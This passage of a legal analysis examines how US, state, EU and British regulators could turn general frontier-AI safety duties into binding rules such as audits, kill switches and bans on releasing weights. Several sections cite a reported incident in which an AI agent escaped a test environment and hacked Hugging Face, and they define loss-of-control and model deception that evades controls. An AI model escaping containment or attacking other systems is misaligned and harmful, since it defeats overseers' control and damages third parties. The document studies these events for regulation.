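The bill would also make this emergency power the only way for any federal official, including the president, to limit a frontier model on the ground that it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could sue over any other action with that purpose or effect, which might include informal pressure that is not final agency action. But the protection depends on the government's reason for acting, so Commerce could argue that it would not have covered the June letter, which was based on the danger that foreign military intelligence would obtain Anthropic's models.

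The provision also gives the government a reason not to read "imminent" broadly. If every lasting danger counted as an imminent catastrophic risk, Commerce would gain emergency power but lose much of its power to regulate by rule, because only an emergency order could restrict a model on the basis of such a danger.

### Redefining coverage every year

The AI Kill Switch Act would have the homeland security secretary, acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), "update by rule" the definitions of *covered entity* and *covered technology*. The secretary would have to consider the burden on small businesses, the need to cover work that could advance AI capabilities in national security, what the systems can do, how companies make model weights available, and any other factor the secretary finds relevant.

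CISA's power to update the definition is an express power to define terms, the clearest kind of delegation under *Loper Bright*. CISA could replace the revenue test with one based on a system's abilities, and a court would mainly check whether it had considered the factors and explained its choice. But the word "update" sets some limit. In *Biden v. Nebraska*, the Supreme Court read a power to "modify" student-aid provisions as allowing only modest changes. A small company brought under the law could similarly argue that replacing the revenue test goes beyond updating the definition.

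CISA would have no such power over the term *covered incident*, which determines when the government may order a shutdown. The bill itself defines the term, although Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes the agency as deciding which incidents count. Parts of the definition are very broad, including any "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. No harm is necessary, so a customer-service chatbot that started offering unauthorized refunds might qualify. An order would have to be proportionate to the incident, which should rule out shutting down the model over a few refunds.

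The definition may also be too narrow to cover the event that drew attention to the bill. In July, an AI agent built on OpenAI's models, one of them unreleased, broke out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI said the hack happened during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. The bill excludes events that occur in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that this exclusion covers the hack, while the government could answer that the test ended when the agent got out. An unreleased model also earns no revenue, and the bill does not make clear whether the $500 million revenue test applies to each model separately. CISA could fix the revenue problem in its next yearly rule, but only Congress could change the testing exclusion.

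### Four conditions under an invented licensing clause

Neither House bill makes permission to release a model depend on a general safety standard, so neither is a good test of how far an agency could stretch one. The Senate negotiators' draft, with its "duty of care", may come closer. The examples below use an invented clause:

> A developer may not deploy a frontier model without a license. The agency shall license a developer that takes reasonable measures to prevent catastrophic harm, and may make rules necessary to carry out this section.

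Suppose a new law uses "deploy" to mean making a model available to others, as the FRONTIER Act does, and the Administrative Procedure Act applies in the usual way.

### Condition one: submitting safety test results

The power to make necessary rules is a natural source of authority to ask applicants for evidence of what their models can do, because an agency can hardly judge whether a developer's measures are reasonable without it. The developer's best reply is that reporting to the agency prevents no harm, so it is not a "measure". That reading seems too literal, because it would leave the agency granting licenses without knowing what the models can do. The requirement is also unlikely to raise a major question, since licensing agencies routinely ask for information.

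Whether the agency needs notice and comment depends on what it asks for. Instructions on the format of an application are probably procedural and don't need it. A list of compulsory tests is less likely to count as procedural, because a developer would have to pay for tests it might never have chosen to run. If the agency also set a passing score, it would need notice and comment for much the same reason as the eight-foot fence requirement did.

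The limit on an agency's interpretation changes if Congress leaves the choice of tests to developers. Under the FRONTIER Act, a framework must explain how the developer identifies the risk thresholds "utilized by such developer", and the developer must publish the results of its own assessments. Commerce could probably insist that every framework include a threshold for biological weapons, but a developer would have a good argument that it may set that threshold itself.

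### Condition two: passing a third-party evaluation

A rule requiring an outside audit has a fair chance of being upheld under a "reasonable measures" clause, at least in a court that follows *Lesko*. A rule requiring the developer to pass the audit is harder to defend, because the clause makes the agency decide whether the developer's measures are reasonable. If a failed audit automatically led to refusal of a license, the auditor would be making that decision instead.

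The agency could answer that it wrote the standard and the evaluator only applies it. That answer is convincing for a test with a fixed score, but much less so for a broad professional opinion on whether a company manages its risks well. The agency could avoid most of the problem, including the constitutional part, by requiring an evaluation and then making its own decision.

The agency would also have to explain why it did not test the models itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that, because there are roughly five frontier labs, government assessments could be faster and more independent than those from a private system built from scratch. If a developer raised this in its comments, the agency would have to give a reason beyond preferring private auditors.

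An evaluation requirement would not normally be a major question, but a shortage of evaluators could make it one. If only two firms were qualified and each had a year's backlog, the rule would stop most releases, and developers would call it a moratorium that Congress never authorized. The FRONTIER Act reduces this risk by giving the largest developers up to a year to hire an evaluator after Commerce licenses one that has room for a client.

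If the agency wants the condition in every license, it should use notice and comment. Otherwise, it should give reasons specific to each developer.

The agency's position would be much weaker if the statute sorted developers into tiers. The FRONTIER Act, for example, requires licensed evaluators only for the largest companies, while the tier below needs a simpler yearly audit. If Commerce used its power over frameworks to require licensed evaluations from that lower tier too, it would override a distinction Congress made. It would very likely lose in court, even though those developers' frameworks must explain how they use third parties to assess risk.

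### Condition three: limits on internal use

Developers use their models internally for work such as writing code and running experiments, before release or sometimes instead of it. Suppose the agency adds a condition that licensed developers must have a person approve each AI research experiment that an unreleased model runs.

The July hack strongly supports the agency's position because it shows that a model can do damage before customers have access to it. The invented clause refers to catastrophic harm in general, not just harm from released products. The agency might reasonably deny a license to a company that cannot contain its own models.

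But the clause requires a license only for deployment, so a developer that never deployed its models could run the same experiments without approval. Regulating only developers that deploy models would be a strange way for Congress to control a danger unrelated to deployment. A court would probably find that the best reading of the clause does not support a general limit on internal research. The agency would have a stronger case for a narrower condition on the model it is licensing, such as keeping it off the internet during the tests that the application requires.

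The major questions doctrine would be a further problem. *Utility Air* lets an agency add controls to a permit that a company already needs, but this agency would be moving from checking products to supervising research. A containment requirement is still recognizably about safety, but a ban on using AI to develop better AI would affect how fast the whole industry advances, and a court might well want clearer authorization from Congress for that.

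If the agency had the power to require approval of every experiment, it would need notice and comment to do so by general rule, since nothing in "reasonable measures" implies that requirement. An order to one developer after an accident would be easier to defend.

Under the FRONTIER Act, frameworks must explain how a developer decides whether to use a model internally. Large developers must also send Commerce a summary of the risks of internal use, normally every three months, and evaluators assess those risks too. These provisions would strengthen the agency's position, so Commerce could require a framework to address internal use in some detail. But the bill expressly authorizes restrictions on internal use only through emergency orders. That would weaken the agency's position on routine restrictions, because it suggests that Congress did not want them.

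According to Kelley, Subramanyam wants to add model containment language to the bill because of the July hack. A containment rule would be easy to defend if Congress included that language, but if Congress voted it down and passed the rest of the bill, developers would cite the vote against any similar rule.

### Condition four: a ban on releasing model weights

This condition is the closest call under the major questions doctrine, and the justices might well divide over it as described earlier. But the agency would first have to persuade a court that the ordinary reading of the clause supports a ban.

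The agency's best argument is that publishing weights is a form of deployment, so the clause already requires permission for it. Once strangers have copies, the developer cannot add a safeguard or withdraw the model, and if the model is dangerous enough, keeping the weights private may be the only reasonable measure. The developer would answer that "reasonable measures" are precautions taken while doing something, and that the power to require precautions does not include the power to forbid the activity. A ban on publishing the weights of any licensed model would also cover many models whose weights add little to what criminals can already do.

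The agency would be in a much stronger position if it refused permission for open release one model at a time, with evidence about each, than if it imposed a flat ban. Individual refusals would look like ordinary licensing, and the agency would not need a rule at the start. A flat ban would require notice and comment, and the agency would have to explain why it had rejected alternatives such as a delay before publication.

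A general ban on publishing model weights would probably fail at this stage under the FRONTIER Act. The bill gives "releasing a model weight" as an example of a change that can require a new risk assessment, and requires frameworks to cover cybersecurity for "nonpublic" weights. Both phrases imply that developers may publish some weights. The commerce secretary could still block a particular release with an emergency order.

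The AI Kill Switch Act does not mention a ban on publishing model weights, yet CISA could derive one from it more easily. A covered company must keep the ability to shut down its system and to stop *inference* (running the model). It cannot do either for copies on other people's computers. CISA could tell companies that publishing weights breaches this duty, and present the ban as something the statute requires rather than a policy choice.

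Developers would argue that the duty covers only systems they operate, and that Congress would not use a provision about off switches to stop the largest companies from publishing models openly. The wording partly supports them, because the duty concerns the technology "of such covered entity", which may exclude a copy held by someone else. But the bill also requires CISA to consider how weights are made available when it decides whom to cover, so Congress evidently had open models in mind. A court might find the two readings about equally good, and the major questions doctrine could then lead it to rule for the developers.

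### Giving the agency power to define terms

The simplest way for Congress to let an agency decide what "reasonable measures" are is to add "as the agency defines by rule". Those words would largely avoid the dispute that split the judges in *Lesko*, and would make the first two of the four conditions fairly safe. They would help less with the other two, because defining "measures" does not extend a deployment license to cover research.

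One drawback is delay. If the duty has no effect until the agency defines it, developers have nothing to comply with while the agency drafts its rule and defends it in court. Congress can shorten this gap by including a definition that applies in the meantime, as the AI Kill Switch Act does for coverage.

Another drawback is that the next administration inherits the discretion. A court that must accept a demanding definition of "reasonable measures" would usually have to accept a lenient one too, if the agency explained it. Under a president who opposes AI regulation, the agency could read the same words as imposing a very weak duty. Congress can protect against this by setting a minimum. The FRONTIER Act, for example, lets Commerce add to the nine subjects its framework rules must cover but not drop any.

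Congress should also consider which agency gets the power. CISA specializes in cybersecurity, so it might seem like the wrong agency to decide which models matter for biological weapons. The AI Kill Switch Act largely solves this by directing CISA to consider biological capabilities. S. 5616, a bill in the previous U.S. Congress, would instead have created an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office, whose mission would have been harder to dispute.

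### Listing factors

A list of factors limits an agency's power most when the agency may consider nothing else. When Commerce adjusts the thresholds in the FRONTIER Act, it must consider technical efficiency, the cost of developing models, inflation and the effect on companies. If it exempted a developer's models because the company had cooperated with the military, a court could strike down the exemption for relying on a factor Congress had not allowed. The exemption would be much harder to challenge under the AI Kill Switch Act, which lets the secretary consider anything relevant.

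Lists also make rules slower to write and easier to attack, because the agency has to address every item and a challenger needs to find only one it handled badly. Short deadlines make this worse. CISA would have 90 days to publish a proposal, take comments, answer them and finish its first rules. It might claim good cause to skip the comments, but courts have often refused to accept a deadline alone as good cause. Commerce's 180 days for its framework rules would also be tight.

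### Thresholds the agency can change

If the statute sets a numerical threshold, the agency doesn't have to justify it. Nobody could challenge a statutory threshold of 10²⁶ operations as arbitrary in the way that Hoctor challenged the eight-foot fence requirement, because Congress may choose a number without explaining it.

Numerical thresholds become outdated as training methods improve, and the FRONTIER Act lets Commerce adjust its thresholds only upward. Suppose better methods halve the computing needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁶ operations by using an eighth as many, and the new model would fall outside the law. The bill directs Commerce to take such advances into account and to set each threshold where it best captures dangerous models, but a court would almost certainly hold that these instructions do not let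 Commerce lower the number, however strong its evidence.

The AI Kill Switch Act measures computing by its price, so its starting threshold also becomes less protective as prices fall. If the price of cloud computing halves, a developer can use twice as much before the Act covers its system. CISA could correct this in its yearly update.

An agency with the power to lower thresholds could bring in thousands of small companies and face the same objection as the EPA in *Utility Air*. Congress could allow reductions down to a stated floor, perhaps 10²⁵ operations, and require the agency to find that models in the new range present a catastrophic risk. The agency could then adjust the threshold to some extent as technology changes, while Congress would still decide how far the law reaches. The floor would eventually become outdated too, but Congress would have more time to act.

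### Expiry dates and deadlines

Congress can also give an agency broad power for a limited time. The June draft of the FRONTIER Act put a time limit on a different kind of provision, one that would have blocked state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The July bill has no end date for that provision or for Commerce's rulemaking powers.

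If a licensing law expired after five years, Congress would have to look at what the agency had done with it. If Congress renewed the law without changing the agency's interpretations, the agency could cite the renewal as approval, which would strengthen its position in court. But Congress might fail to act, as it often does, and then the license conditions would disappear whether or not they were working. Developers might also put off expensive changes as the expiration date approached.

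Deadlines for individual decisions have a similar drawback. The Institute for Security and Technology criticizes a proposal that would require CAISI, a testing center in the Commerce Department, to evaluate each model before release. CAISI could not block a model, and the developer could release it if CAISI missed the deadline. If CAISI had too few staff, models could therefore be released without an evaluation. If developers instead had to wait for the agency's decision, officials could block a model by doing nothing. The Administrative Procedure Act's requirement that agencies act within a reasonable time might not prevent this, because a few months could cover most of a model's commercial life. Congress could set a short deadline and let the agency extend it once, in writing, for a reason specific to the model.

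## State, European Union and British law on the same question

Congress has not yet passed a frontier AI law, but California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. The European Union's AI Act imposes a duty at least as open-ended as "reasonable measures". A British regulator had to decide whether a law about social media and search engines covers chatbots.

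### Why Loper Bright does not bind state courts

*Loper Bright* interpreted the federal Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how courts review federal agencies, so the decision does not apply when a state agency interprets a state statute. Each state's highest court is the final authority on what that state's laws mean, and states therefore differ on whether courts defer to agencies' interpretations. In 2018, six years before *Loper Bright*, Florida's voters banned such deference in the state constitution, and Wisconsin's supreme court ended it in Wisconsin.

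California's rule comes from its Supreme Court's decision in *Yamaha Corp. of America v. State Bd. of Equalization* (1998). Yamaha stored musical instruments in a California warehouse and gave some of them away as promotional gifts. The state tax board charged it about $700,000, partly for gifts to people in other states. An appeals court sided with the board because of an "annotation" in the board's tax guide, a short summary of its lawyers' opinion on such gifts.

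The California Supreme Court reversed because the appeals court had treated a legal opinion as law. When the legislature gives an agency power to make law, the agency's rules bind courts as statutes do, and a judge asks only whether a rule is within the delegated power and reasonably necessary to the statute's purpose. When the agency merely interprets a statute, the judge decides what it means and weighs the agency's view much as in *Skidmore*, which the court drew on. That view counts for more if senior officials considered the question carefully or the agency took public comments.

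By 1998, California had a rule much like the one *Loper Bright* later adopted for federal agencies. The California rule still applies, and a state attorney general's opinion, *CA Opinion No. 23-701* (2025), relied on *Yamaha* a year after *Loper Bright*.

Unlike the federal act, California's administrative procedure act generally requires notice and comment even for a rule that only interprets a statute, unless the interpretation is the only legally tenable one. In *Tidewater Marine Western v. Bradshaw* (1996), the state supreme court gave no weight to a labor agency's written policy on overtime for maritime workers, because the agency had adopted it without notice and comment, and interpreted the law itself. If a California agency announced on its website that "reasonable measures" include an outside audit, the announcement would probably be void, even if a court later agreed with the interpretation.

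### California lets developers write the test

California's SB 53 places its main duty on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train a model with over 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a safety framework and comply with it, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including its risk thresholds, its use of outside assessors and the risks of using its models internally.

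The law does not set a minimum level of safety and mentions "due care" only in a statement of legislative intent. A developer that promises an outside audit before every release can owe up to $1 million for skipping one, while a developer that explains why it relies mainly on its own testing has probably complied.

SB 53 divides responsibility among three state bodies, and none of them can add a safety requirement:

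- The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports. It may make regulations only to designate federal reporting rules that developers can follow instead of the state's.
- The Department of Technology must recommend updates to the main definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them.
- The attorney general can sue for penalties but has no power under SB 53 to make rules.

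If the Office of Emergency Services declared that every framework must include an audit, a developer could object that the office lacked the power to require one and had not followed the right procedure. The attorney general could argue for the same interpretation in a lawsuit, but under *Yamaha* a court would probably give little weight to an interpretation adopted for a single case.

These limits mattered after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in July. The state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Most of the law's incident categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, which SB 53 defines much as the FRONTIER Act does. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to escape its controls, outside an evaluation designed to elicit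 that behavior. California has to amend the statute to change these categories, while an agency with power to define "critical safety incident" could have changed the definition within months.

There is a reasonable case for giving agencies so little power. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that SB 53 lets companies design their own risk management because they hold much of the expertise, while the government collects evidence for later laws. AEI also thinks transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But a developer can reduce its own legal duties by rewriting its framework, if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

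Governor Newsom appears to want more. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that in September he ordered state agencies to recommend policies on mandatory independent verification and kill switches. He asked for recommendations because, like the president, he cannot create such duties by order.

### New York gives an office power to make rules

New York's legislature first passed a broader duty in its 2025 bill, the RAISE Act, which would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Under an agreement with her, the legislature replaced the text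 with a version modeled on SB 53, which she signed in March.

The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027. It puts an office in the Department of Financial Services in charge, and that office opened its registration portal on November 10, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the state attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

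New York differs most from California in section 1429, set out in the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026). The section authorizes the office to adopt rules "as needed" to implement the law. The office may also consider additional reporting or publication requirements that would promote safety and transparency.

The office could therefore require developers to publish the results of any outside audit, or to explain why they had none. Whether it could require the audit itself is much less clear. An audit requirement has some support, because the power to implement the law resembles the rulemaking clause in *Lesko* and a framework must describe "in detail" how a developer handles outside assessments. But the only new requirements the section mentions concern information, and the legislature had just removed the general safety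 standard that an audit requirement would most naturally implement.

New York's courts have their own way of limiting such clauses. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), the state's highest court struck down indoor smoking rules that a health council had adopted under a very broad public-health statute. The council had balanced health against business interests on its own, with almost no legislative guidance, after the legislature had repeatedly failed to agree on the subject. In 2014 the court relied on *Boreali* to strike down New York City's 16-ounce limit on sugary drinks. A developer could argue that an audit requirement would likewise settle a policy dispute that belongs to the legislature. The office would answer that it has technical expertise and a statute specific to this industry, but the bill's history makes the developer's argument fairly strong.

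A large developer also may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the office's costs. Like registration under the FRONTIER Act, this requirement is close to a weak license. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", which gives officials some room to ask about more than owners and addresses, but they have no express power to refuse a complete statement. The penalty for not filing is only $1,000 a day plus any unpaid costs.

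The New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would fill the gap. It would require the office to set minimum standards for frameworks by July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk", and to review them every year. An audit rule would then rest on an express instruction to turn a general standard into specific requirements. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill is modest evidence that the power it would grant does not exist yet.

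### What the European Commission may do with Article 55

The European Union's AI Act applies its strictest duties for general-purpose models to those with "systemic risk". It presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American laws. *Article 55*, as published by activeMind.legal, requires developers of these models to test them, report serious incidents and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level".

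"Systemic risk" is a much broader term than California's "catastrophic risk" because it includes harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The European Commission enforces these duties through its AI Office and has several instruments for making them more specific.

The European Commission can publish guidelines on how it understands the AI Act, but they do not bind companies or courts. Its July 2025 guidelines treat the use of 10²³ operations in training as an indication that a model is general-purpose. An American agency that enforced such a number as a rule would face the objection that defeated the eight-foot fence requirement. The Commission avoids much of that problem by calling its number indicative and acknowledging that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The guidelines still have some legal effect, because EU courts expect the Commission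 to follow them or justify departing from them.

Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models with input from developers and others, and the Commission found it adequate in August 2025. Its safety chapter is far more detailed than Article 55 and calls for independent outside evaluators in many cases. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. The code is voluntary, but under Article 55 a company that neither follows an approved code nor meets a European standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

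**Implementing acts** are binding measures that set uniform conditions for carrying out a law. The 2024 wording of Article 56(6) lets the Commission use one to approve a code and give it "general validity" across the EU, after a committee of national representatives has voted. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July, so the current wording may differ. The Act does not define general validity. If approval made the code compulsory for everyone, that would be hard to reconcile with a company's right to show that it complies by other means.

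**Delegated acts** can amend or supplement a law, so they come closest to legislative rules. The AI Act lets the Commission use them to change the 10²⁵ threshold, the criteria for systemic risk and the technical documentation that developers must keep, but not to add duties to Article 55. The European Parliament or the Council, which represents member governments, can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by another three.

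### The essential elements of a law

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also limits what the legislature may delegate. A delegated act may deal only with "non-essential elements", and the legislature must decide the essential ones itself.

The leading case, *Parliament v Council* (2012), concerned border patrols. EU law allowed the Council to adopt additional measures on border surveillance without the full legislative procedure. In 2010 the Council used this power to adopt rules letting patrols stop and search ships at sea and take the people on board to a country outside the EU. The Court of Justice annulled the rules, reasoning that the legislature had to decide on such powers because they involve political choices and may seriously interfere with fundamental rights.

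The EU rule on essential elements resembles the major questions doctrine, but Congress can usually satisfy the American doctrine by authorizing the agency clearly. In the EU, clear wording does not help if the choice is an essential element, because the treaty prohibits delegating it. The EU rule is therefore closer to the nondelegation doctrine, except that the Court of Justice has actually applied its rule in recent decades.

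The Commission can probably change the compute threshold without much legal risk, because the legislature chose the purpose and expressly allowed the adjustment. A general ban on publishing model weights would be much riskier. The Commission has no delegated power to impose one, and even if the Act were amended to provide that power, a court might consider the future of open models a political choice.

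It is less clear whether the Commission could require outside evaluation through an implementing act, which may add detail to a law but not substance. The Commission could argue that outside evaluation is a reliable way to carry out the testing that Article 55 already requires. But Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, refers to testing "through internal or independent external testing", as appropriate. A developer could cite those words as evidence that the legislature left the choice open.

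### Withdrawing a model, and enforcement since August

The Commission can also act against one developer at a time. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2026, Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

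Article 93 lets the Commission "request" that a developer mitigate a risk if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The word "request" is misleading, because the Commission can fine a developer that does not comply. The 2024 wording requires an evaluation before a mitigation request, but requires only that a withdrawal request be necessary and appropriate. A court would almost certainly require more for withdrawal, because EU law forbids measures that go further than their purpose requires.

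A request under Article 93 is the Commission's most direct way to turn the general duty into a specific one. The Commission needs evidence that the particular model poses a risk and that the requested measure, such as an outside audit or a limit on access, would reduce it. It does not need to show that Article 55 always requires that measure.

The enforcement that news outlets have reported so far is at an earlier stage. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026) reports more than 30 recipients, with some requests about safety and others about copyright and transparency. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even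 recall AI models", as quoted in Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

The EU AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic information requests about agents that had broken into other organizations' systems, including Hugging Face's. It had found that the documents the companies published voluntarily were insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, adds that legal experts dispute whether the Act applies.

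It is unclear whether Article 55 applies to a model before its release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they reach the market, and one of the models in the Hugging Face hack was unreleased. But Article 55 expressly covers risks that stem from a model's "development", which would mean little if the duty began only at release. The Commission says in its guidelines that a model's life cycle starts with its main training run. That interpretation seems sensible for a model the developer later sells in the EU, but it is weaker for one that never leaves the laboratory. The Court of Justice would decide the question and would not have to accept the Commission's view.

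EU courts give the Commission more room on scientific judgments. In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the General Court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not established that this use made human infections harder to treat. It held that EU institutions could act before the danger was certain but not on a purely hypothetical risk. The courts would probably apply a similar rule to an AI developer, so test results showing a dangerous ability could justify a restriction, but speculation about what a future model might do would not.

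### British courts and the limits of a regulator's power

British judges have long decided for themselves what a regulator's statute means. In *Anisminic v Foreign Compensation Commission* (1968), a commission rejected a mining company's claim for compensation for property it had lost in Egypt after the Suez crisis. The statute barred courts from questioning the commission's decisions, but the House of Lords, then the highest court, set this one aside because the commission had misread the rules on who could claim.

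But a vague word can leave a regulator some choice. In *R v Monopolies and Mergers Commission, ex parte South Yorkshire Transport* (1993), the commission could investigate a merger only if it affected a "substantial part" of the United Kingdom. A bus company argued that its area, less than 2% of the country's land, was too small. The House of Lords decided for itself what kind of test the word "substantial" created. It then held that reasonable people could apply the test differently, so a court should intervene only if the commission's conclusion was irrational. This is close to how *Loper Bright* treats words such as "reasonable", although the British court did not need to find that the statute separately delegated this choice to the commission.

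### Ofcom and AI chatbots

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires online services to take "proportionate" measures against illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator, writes codes of practice that recommend specific measures, and the government lays them before Parliament, which can reject them. A service that follows the codes counts as complying. It may use other measures instead, but must be able to show that they meet the duty.

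The Act covers services where users can encounter content from other users, search services and services that publish pornography. It does not list chatbots as a category, but Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that some chatbots were covered. A site where users share chatbots they have made is a user-to-user service, and a chatbot that searches several websites can be a search service. Generative tools that produce pornographic images must keep children out.

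This looks like interpretation rather than a new duty, because each example fits a definition that Parliament had already written. Ofcom also accepted that the definitions have limits. A chatbot that talks to one user at a time, doesn't search the web and can't produce pornography falls outside them, even if its advice is dangerous.

That gap mattered in January 2026, when Ofcom opened an investigation into the social network X over sexualized images of real people made with its Grok chatbot. Ofcom could investigate X because users shared the images there. It said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate Grok service because of the way the Act applies to chatbots.

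In February the government announced that it would close the gap by amending the Crime and Policing Bill to give all chatbot providers duties to protect users from illegal content. Ofcom could have tried a broader reading first, for instance by treating a chatbot as another "user", but it would probably have lost in court, and the case could have taken longer than the amendment. The US Commerce Department, by contrast, applied export controls to remote use in June without waiting for Congress.

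A government with a secure majority in Parliament can fix a gap like this much more easily than an American president, but any new powers for ministers would also have limits. In *R (Public Law Project) v Lord Chancellor* (2016), ministers had a power to "vary or omit" the services covered by legal aid, and they used it to exclude most people who had not lived lawfully in Britain for a year. The UK Supreme Court struck down the exclusion because the power covered types of service, not groups of people. It added that courts should read a power to amend an Act of Parliament narrowly when its scope is in doubt.

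### Turning a general duty into a binding test

Suppose a regulator in each system wants to make outside audits compulsory for developers of frontier models.

| System | What the regulator would have to do | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency under a "reasonable measures" law | Show that Congress delegated the choice, then make a rule through notice and comment | A court may find no delegation |
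| California, SB 53 | Ask the legislature to amend the law, or enforce an audit promise in a developer's own framework | No state body can add safety requirements |
| New York, RAISE Act | Make a rule under section 1429 | The power probably covers information about audits, not the audits themselves |
| European Union, Article 55 | Rely on the code of practice, or evaluate a model and request a specific measure | Developers may use other adequate means, and essential choices belong to the legislature |
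| Britain, if a law like the Online Safety Act covered frontier models | Put audits in a code that Parliament does not reject, or order one developer to take specific steps after finding a breach | Developers may use other measures that meet the duty |

The European and British codes work much like the presumption that Judge Posner suggested in *Hoctor*. The regulator does not have to prove that audits are the only correct reading of the duty, and it can revise the standard without changing the statute.

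This approach depends on the regulator having the staff to judge the alternatives. A regulator that accepts weak alternatives leaves the general duty vague in practice, while rejecting every alternative turns the code into a binding rule.
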